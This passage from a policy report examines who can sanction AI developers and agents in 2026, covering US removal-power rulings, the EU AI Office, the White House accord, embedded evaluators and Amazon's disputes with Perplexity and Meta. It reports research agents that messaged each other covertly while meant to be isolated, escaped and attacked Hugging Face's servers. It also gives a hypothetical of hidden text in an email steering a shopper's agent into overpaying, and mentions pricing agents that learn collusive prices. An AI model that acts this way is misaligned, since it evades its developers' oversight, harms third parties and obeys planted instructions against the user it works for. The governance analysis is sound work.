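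Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises it. It identified three such powers at the FTC: making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. A federal agency that could fine AI developers or suspend their agents would almost certainly have at least one of these powers.

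The dissenting justices objected that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials, and that the decision unsettles more than a century of practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

A president who opposes a case against an AI firm can therefore dismiss the officials pursuing it. A president could also press the agency to pursue a firm for political reasons. The FTC's current investigation of AI companies shows that officials who can be dismissed do sometimes investigate the industry. But it is weak evidence of independence, because Trump had himself pointed to law enforcement as the way to "rein things in", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential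 consumer harms*.

An earlier case better illustrates political influence on a sanction. In 2024, the FTC banned the writing assistant Rytr from offering services that probably helped users write false or misleading reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then directed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order that December, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes as the first action under the plan. By then, only two of the FTC's five seats had active members, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

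The commissioners also had a legal reason for the reversal, because they found the original complaint had not shown a violation. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had voted against the case in 2024, before the plan existed. The reversal might therefore have happened without White House pressure. But a company that expects a sanction to last only until the next election has less reason to change its conduct.

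### Protections that remain in the United States

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court noted that powers of an "investigative and informative nature" might not be executive. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a body that investigated AI incidents and published its findings, but couldn't punish anyone, from dismissal by the president, though the Court hasn't ruled that such protection would be valid. Officials whom the president could dismiss would still decide whether to act on the findings, but publication would make it harder for them to deny that an incident had occurred.

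The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has kept its independence. In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that before removing a governor, the president must give them notice of the charges and a chance to answer. Courts can review the dismissal and let the governor stay in office during the review.

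The Court based this exception on the history of the country's first national banks, which AI regulators can't claim as predecessors. Congress also couldn't avoid the problem by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), the Court stated that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

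Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. It warns that either rule could slow the agency or stop it from acting.

If the FTC had needed at least three members to act, its two remaining commissioners couldn't have cancelled the Rytr order, but they couldn't have opened a new case either. Such a rule can also make an agency easier to disable, because a president can dismiss members until too few remain. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in January 2025. A supermajority rule that applied only to dropping cases and cancelling sanctions would avoid some of these problems, though it would also make mistaken sanctions harder to reverse.

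*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive. It doesn't prevent American states or other countries from protecting their own officials.

### Refusal to carry out a ruling

Unlike the weather service, which controls its own servers, an enforcer that covers many platforms has to rely on other companies, such as the hosts that run the agents, the firms that process their payments and the marketplaces where they trade. These companies may refuse to cooperate because they would lose a customer, because they fear a lawsuit or because another country's law forbids it.

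Even a high rate of compliance may not be enough. Suppose an agent can run on any of ten hosts, and each independently carries out 95 per cent of rulings. The chance that at least one host refuses a given ruling is 40 per cent, and the agent needs only one. If the agent also needs one of three payment firms, and these comply at the same rate, the chance that at least one firm refuses is about 14 per cent. An enforcer that sends its ruling to both groups therefore reduces the agent's chance of escape to about 6 per cent, because the agent needs a refusal from each group.

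The enforcer can also ask for a law that requires companies to follow its rulings and protects them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith. But a host that can be fined for ignoring a ruling, and isn't liable for following a mistaken one, has little reason to question any ruling. An honest firm subject to a mistaken ruling would then lose its hosting and payment services at the same time, and would have to get both restored.

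### More than one enforcer

If several bodies can act against the same breach, disabling one doesn't end enforcement. For instance, the president can't dismiss a state's attorney general. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safety of its models.

However, one enforcer may try to limit another. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) describes a policy statement that the FTC released in the days after the ruling. In it, the agency claimed that the federal law it enforces could override certain state AI laws, though it acknowledged that the law has no explicit provision for this. The statement closely followed the White House's AI agenda. If courts accepted the claim, a president who controlled the FTC would also have some control over what states could enforce.

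Having several enforcers costs more, and firms may face conflicting orders. Information can also get lost between enforcers. Rost gives the example of COMPAS and similar sentencing tools. States choose their own tools, so no single failure can compromise the whole country, but no body monitors the tools across states, and the states don't share data on how well they work.

A second enforcer can also replace the first instead of backing it up. The SEC and the PCAOB share authority over auditors, and the SEC can take an auditor to court. The official in charge of the SEC's new enforcement group says there is room for both, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. But if the PCAOB's enforcement work shrinks while the SEC's grows, auditors could eventually face only one enforcer again.

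### An enforcer that nobody can stop

If an AI enforcer had guaranteed funding, officials nobody could dismiss, and hosts that had to obey it, it could keep suspending honest agents for years because of a bad threshold. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI agents, whoever controlled the enforcer could also pressure them all just by threatening to suspend those agents.

The majority in *Slaughter* made a general case against insulating officials in this way, arguing that voters know whom to blame and remove when one elected person is responsible. It also argued that shielding an agency from the president often makes the agency more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. The PCAOB's experience fits this pattern, since a levy that made it less dependent on Congress left it dependent on the SEC.

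A presidential election is a crude way to correct an enforcer, because voters use the same vote to decide on the economy, immigration and everything else. Presidential control also does little to limit concentrated power, because whoever controls the enforcer's officials also controls its off switch.

A direct limit on the enforcer's power may help more. For example, the law could require a court's approval to suspend more than 5 per cent of registered agents in a day. This would slow the response to a large attack. With 10,000 registered agents, the enforcer could suspend only 500 in a day without approval, fewer than the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

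The table compares ways to stop an enforcer or one of its decisions. The last two are general designs, and the three-day limit is only an example.

| Design | Who can intervene | For how long | What review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside control | Nobody | Not applicable | None |
| FTC after *Slaughter* | The president, by dismissing commissioners | No limit | Elections |
| Federal Reserve after *Cook* | The president, by dismissing a governor for cause | Permanent if courts uphold it | Notice and a chance to respond, then the courts |
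| PCAOB | The SEC, through budgets and appointments | Budgets last a year, appointments longer | Mainly the SEC's own judgment |
| Court order | A judge, usually at the request of someone affected | Until the case ends, or earlier | Appeal |
| Short pause | Any one of several named outsiders | Three days | A court must approve any extension |

The short pause is the only one of these that can stop an enforcer quickly without giving anyone lasting control over it. Its holders will often have to act before they know whether the enforcer has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty enforcer costs honest firms $54,000 a day, as the loose threshold did in the earlier example, while stopping a sound one would allow $20,000 of damage a day. If q is the probability that the enforcer is faulty, a pause reduces the expected harm when

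q × 54,000 > (1 − q) × 20,000,

which means when q is above about 27 per cent. A holder of this power doesn't need to be sure. If stopping a sound enforcer would instead allow $500,000 of damage a day, q would have to be above about 90 per cent. An enforcer could therefore have a switch that is easy to use for its request caps and a much stricter procedure for its blocks on dangerous acts.

Repeated pauses could disable the enforcer as effectively as a dismissal. If five people could each pause it for three days a month, together they could keep it off for half the month. The limit on pauses should therefore apply to everyone's pauses combined, and nobody whose agents face an open case should be able to pause the enforcer.

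## Who sanctions AI behaviour in 2026

In 2026, regulators could investigate and fine the companies that build AI models, while online stores and other private firms blocked AI agents from their own systems. Few of these bodies had somebody to do every part of enforcement: writing the rules, detecting breaches, judging them, imposing sanctions, paying for the work and reviewing the decisions.

### The European Commission's AI Office

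The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces its rules on general-purpose models, including those behind most AI agents. The rules took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

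The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. If the AI Office caught one breach in four and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine per breach would be €300 million, which could deter breaches worth up to that amount to the company. A developer might gain more than that by releasing a model months before its rivals.

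An order to withdraw a model could matter more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers and covered the safety and security of their models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. If a company's answers are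 inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still collecting basic facts. By late November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

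*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Companies that see no penalties may conclude that they are unlikely to face any. But a hasty fine that a court later overturned would also weaken deterrence.

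The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

Anyone can also report breaches through the main complaints tool, except a developer's breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on the developer's model can complain about those breaches, and people who work with the developer can report them anonymously as whistleblowers. A company whose servers an AI agent has attacked may fit neither description. It could still write to the Commission, but it has no dedicated channel, even though it may hold some of the best evidence.

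The Commission investigates, judges and sanctions. The simulated market divided these three functions between separate programs. The main outside check comes after the Commission imposes a fine, when the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. They are much less likely to review a decision not to impose one. This matters because the Commission also handles trade with the United States. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

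### American regulators and state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The FTC's investigation of AI laboratories relies on its general powers to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. A developer might have deceived its customers if it told them its agents were isolated when they weren't. Consumer protection law is harder to apply to an attack by research agents on another company's servers.

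For a first breach of that law, the FTC usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order. This approach, like the simulated market's ladder, which starts with a warning, does little to deter a single profitable breach.

At the state level, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can check whether a developer has working procedures for responding to alerts, but it is slow to catch a particular failure. The ExploitGym agents started leaving messages for each other in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July. An auditor who visited every January would not have arrived until six months after the attack.

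Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, much as in a regulatory market, and give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate would lose that defence, which would give the private body a real sanction with which to influence developers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by auditors. Auditors need such oversight for a certificate to mean anything.

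### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

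The monitoring should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This covers what happened at Hugging Face. But none of the four commitments includes a penalty or requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

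The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit to a narrow set of risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the point about scope is still valid.

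Suppose a developer has 20 safety controls, five of which don't work. If the developer asks the auditor to examine ten controls that it knows are sound, the auditor will find nothing wrong. If the auditor picks ten at random, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will be faulty. Both audits could be honest and cost the same.

Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Companies can already buy more frequent checks than Illinois's annual audits. One new service combines a standard security audit with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting.

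The signatories will meet to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit may decide what counts as a good audit. They have a reason to make the standard credible, since customers and legislators will take an audit less seriously if every company passes it, but they have less reason to agree on a test that one of them would fail.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some developers have promised to let outsiders observe their work continuously. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

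Embedded evaluators could notice problems months before a regulator would hear about them. When OpenAI's staff looked into the ExploitGym agents' unusual activity in June, an evaluator working alongside them might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were sending each other messages. METR's six days at OpenAI show that outsiders can learn a lot from internal records, although METR arrived after the attack.

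An evaluator's independence depends on who appoints and pays it. Since these commitments are voluntary, the developer decides whom to admit and on what terms. A developer that also pays its evaluator has the same leverage over it that bond issuers had over the credit-rating agencies they paid. To avoid this, several developers could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators. A developer could still refuse an evaluator access, but the refusal would be public.

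The evaluators can warn a developer's managers and, if their terms allow it, the public, but they can't fine the developer or order it to stop a training run. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements, although they are the ones that govern the most capable AI systems. Rost rates the FDA's accountability for AI medical devices as strong because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

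The EU's whistleblower tool might give an embedded evaluator some indirect power, since it accepts anonymous reports from contractors as well as employees. The AI Office could then use its own powers to investigate. But if only two or three evaluators had seen the evidence, the developer might easily guess who reported it. A legal duty to report serious breaches would protect evaluators better, because nobody could accuse them of choosing to be disloyal.

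### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Sanctions on agents themselves usually come from private companies. Amazon first tried to keep Perplexity's AI agent out of its store by suing the company in November 2025. The agent, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders.

In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. A 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures was a helpful precedent for Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court in that case held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

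On 4 August, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The decision depended on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes. The shopper instructs the agent through a browser on the shopper's own computer. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court also worried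 that a broader reading of the law could make ordinary users guilty of a crime.

The ruling is narrow. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. On 10 September, the court declined to rehear the case, and Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge has since trimmed the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

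If the shopper is the one who accesses the store, the hacking law applies to the person with the least control over how the agent behaves. A shopper can tell an agent to buy batteries but can't change whether it identifies itself to the store, whereas Perplexity can change that for every shopper at once.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon acted in its next dispute without waiting for a court ruling. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to stop Muse from using its store and that Meta declined. From 20 September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

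Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* explains why Amazon used its contract with shoppers rather than robots.txt, a file in which a website lists automated visitors by name and tells them which pages to avoid. Amazon uses the file to tell 99 named visitors to stay out completely. But Meta has not published a name for Muse, and the file can't stop a visitor that ignores it. In Ostrom's terms, robots.txt contains norms, and Amazon needed a rule, which includes an "or else", meaning a penalty for breaking it.

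Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta had never told it that Muse would use the store, because Muse doesn't identify itself, and because Muse appears to capture and store shoppers' login details. Meta says it keeps those details in a separate virtual machine for each user, where the AI model can't see them. Search Engine Journal found no published evidence for Amazon's claim and no independent check of Meta's. An audit of the virtual machine could settle the matter, but neither company has to agree to one.

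Amazon can reasonably want agents to identify themselves, since a store can't enforce its rules on an agent it can't recognise. Amazon says its own Buy for Me agent identifies itself to other stores and lets brands opt out. But Amazon also competes with Muse through its assistant Alexa for Shopping, and it earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025. Agents that skip its product pages threaten that income. Amazon would therefore have had a motive to block Muse even if Muse had been perfectly safe.

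The Perplexity ruling may not protect Meta. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's computer, while Meta's Muse runs on a cloud machine that Meta provides. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open what would happen if a company's control over its assistant gave the company itself access to Amazon's servers.

Infrastructure companies can block a program from many websites at once. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of sites, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in August 2025. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all bots to stay away, then asked Perplexity about them and received answers with details from those sites. Others could repeat this test, which resembles the planted breaches an overseer can use to test an inspector. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare sells tools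 for blocking AI bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

### The working parts compared

The table covers arrangements in place or publicly promised by December 2026. It leaves out Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, and the two California bills.

| | Writes the rules | Detects | Judges | Sanctions | Pays | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | EU legislators | The AI Office, mostly from company documents | The Commission | Corrections, market restrictions and fines | EU budget | EU courts |
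| FTC | Congress and the FTC | The FTC, through subpoenas | The FTC or a federal court | Orders, then fines for breaking them | Mainly Congress | Federal courts |
| White House accord | The signatories | Company staff and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | None specified | Not specified | Nobody outside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The evaluators | The developer | None of their own | Depends on the developer's terms | Nobody outside the company |
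| Amazon's store | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Blocks the agent | Amazon | Amazon, or a court if someone sues |

The people who can best observe a developer's models have no power to punish, and the bodies with that power have to ask the developer for evidence. Embedded evaluators may see an agent's transcripts on the day it misbehaves, but the developer decides how to respond. The AI Office can fine a large company over a billion euros, but in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been.

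Connecting embedded evaluators with regulators would help more than creating another enforcer. For example, a law could require evaluators to report attacks on outside systems to a regulator within 24 hours. Developers would lose some control over their secrets and might admit fewer evaluators, so the law would also have to require developers to admit them.

Amazon detects AI agents on its own servers and can block them itself. But it also writes the rules, judges the cases and competes with some of the companies it blocks.

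### Fast blocks and slow cases

Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has lasted more than a year without a final judgment. A company that can either block an agent or sue over it will usually prefer to block it, especially now that the Ninth Circuit has limited the use of the hacking law.

Part of this difference in speed makes sense, because sanctions that can do more harm deserve more review beforehand. A shopper whose agent can't use Amazon can place the order by hand a minute later. But if the Commission wrongly withdrew a model from the market, thousands of businesses that depended on it might have to stop work.

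The block is much more serious for Meta than for any single shopper, because losing access to Amazon makes its agent less useful. If shoppers switch to Amazon's own assistant during a dispute, a court ruling in Meta's favour two years later won't bring all of them back.

A private block can also stop the wrong visitors. Amazon has not explained how it recognises Muse. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10 million visits to a store come from agents, and the store's detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags one human visit in a thousand. It would block 95,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people, so about one blocked visit in eleven would be human. Angry customers would soon complain, giving the store a reason to fix the detector, but it has less reason to correct a mistaken claim about a competitor's agent.

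Amazon's notice met part of the standard for a fair suspension by naming the terms the agent had broken. It did not give evidence that Meta could check, or offer an appeal to anyone outside Amazon. A store could keep the power to block an agent at once but agree to send disputed cases to an outside reviewer within a few days. The reviewer could examine the agent's software confidentially, which would have helped in assessing the claim about login details. Stores that compete with the agents they block are the least likely to volunteer for such review, so a competition authority might have to require it.

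Private blocks are also easy to escape if an agent can pass for a person. Meta says Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity. A store that punishes agents for identifying themselves therefore gives them a reason to hide. Stores would get more cooperation if they treated agents that identify themselves better than those that don't, for example by giving them rate-limited access to product pages.

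### Dealings that nobody polices

A store can block agents because they have to pass through its servers. When agents from two firms deal with each other directly, there may be no third party that can block them.

Suppose a shopper's agent buys a lamp from a small shop's agent by email. The shop's agent hides text in its message that makes the shopper's agent overpay by $30. Because they trade by email, no marketplace can remove the shop. The shopper could sue, but few people would go to court over $30, and most would never notice the hidden text. The FTC could act against the shop if it learned of enough similar cases. The developer of the shopper's agent could train it to ignore such text but could not punish the shop. If this happened to 100,000 shoppers, they would lose $3 million in total, possibly without anyone complaining.

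AI agents that set prices raise a different problem. Competition authorities can impose large fines on companies that fix prices, but they usually need to show that the companies agreed to do it. If two firms' agents separately learn that high prices are profitable, there may be no agreement to find, and the authorities may have no rule to apply.

In Europe, responsibility is also split. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and the AI systems they build on those models. National authorities supervise most systems that other companies build. Like competing private regulators, each national authority might see only a few of the agents that together overload a service. The service can still cap their requests, but if the harm doesn't pass through a shared server, nobody can add up the total.

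*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares AI governance with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators examined banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. A technique that defeats the safeguards of one developer's agents may also work on similar agents from other developers, before any of them has finished its own review. In the United States, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, nor CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, can require companies to report AI incidents.

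Another gap is AI systems that companies use only internally, which Mehta notes are largely outside any formal regime. Mehta also notes that developers often use their most capable models internally first. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. The Commission's questions to OpenAI show that a regulator can ask about an internal model once it has harmed somebody outside the company, but it would be better for regulators to know about the risk earlier.

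Mehta proposes that developers send standard reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts with plans for responding. The clearinghouse would also estimate how much damage each model could do, by multiplying three numbers:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. The higher the score, the stronger the safeguards the developer would need.

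Suppose a model has a C of 100 and an A of 0.9. If the developer believes the model is isolated and sets R at 0.01, the score is only 0.9. If the model then gets out and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 45, but by then the safeguards are too late. Mehta would therefore set a minimum R for highly capable models, even if they appear isolated. With a minimum of 0.1, the model would have started with a score of 9. The ExploitGym agents were also supposed to be isolated, so choosing that minimum would have mattered more than accurately measuring the model's training.

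Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot and making it law later. A voluntary clearinghouse could spot a weakness shared by participating developers, but it would have no information about the others and could not make anyone fix the problem.
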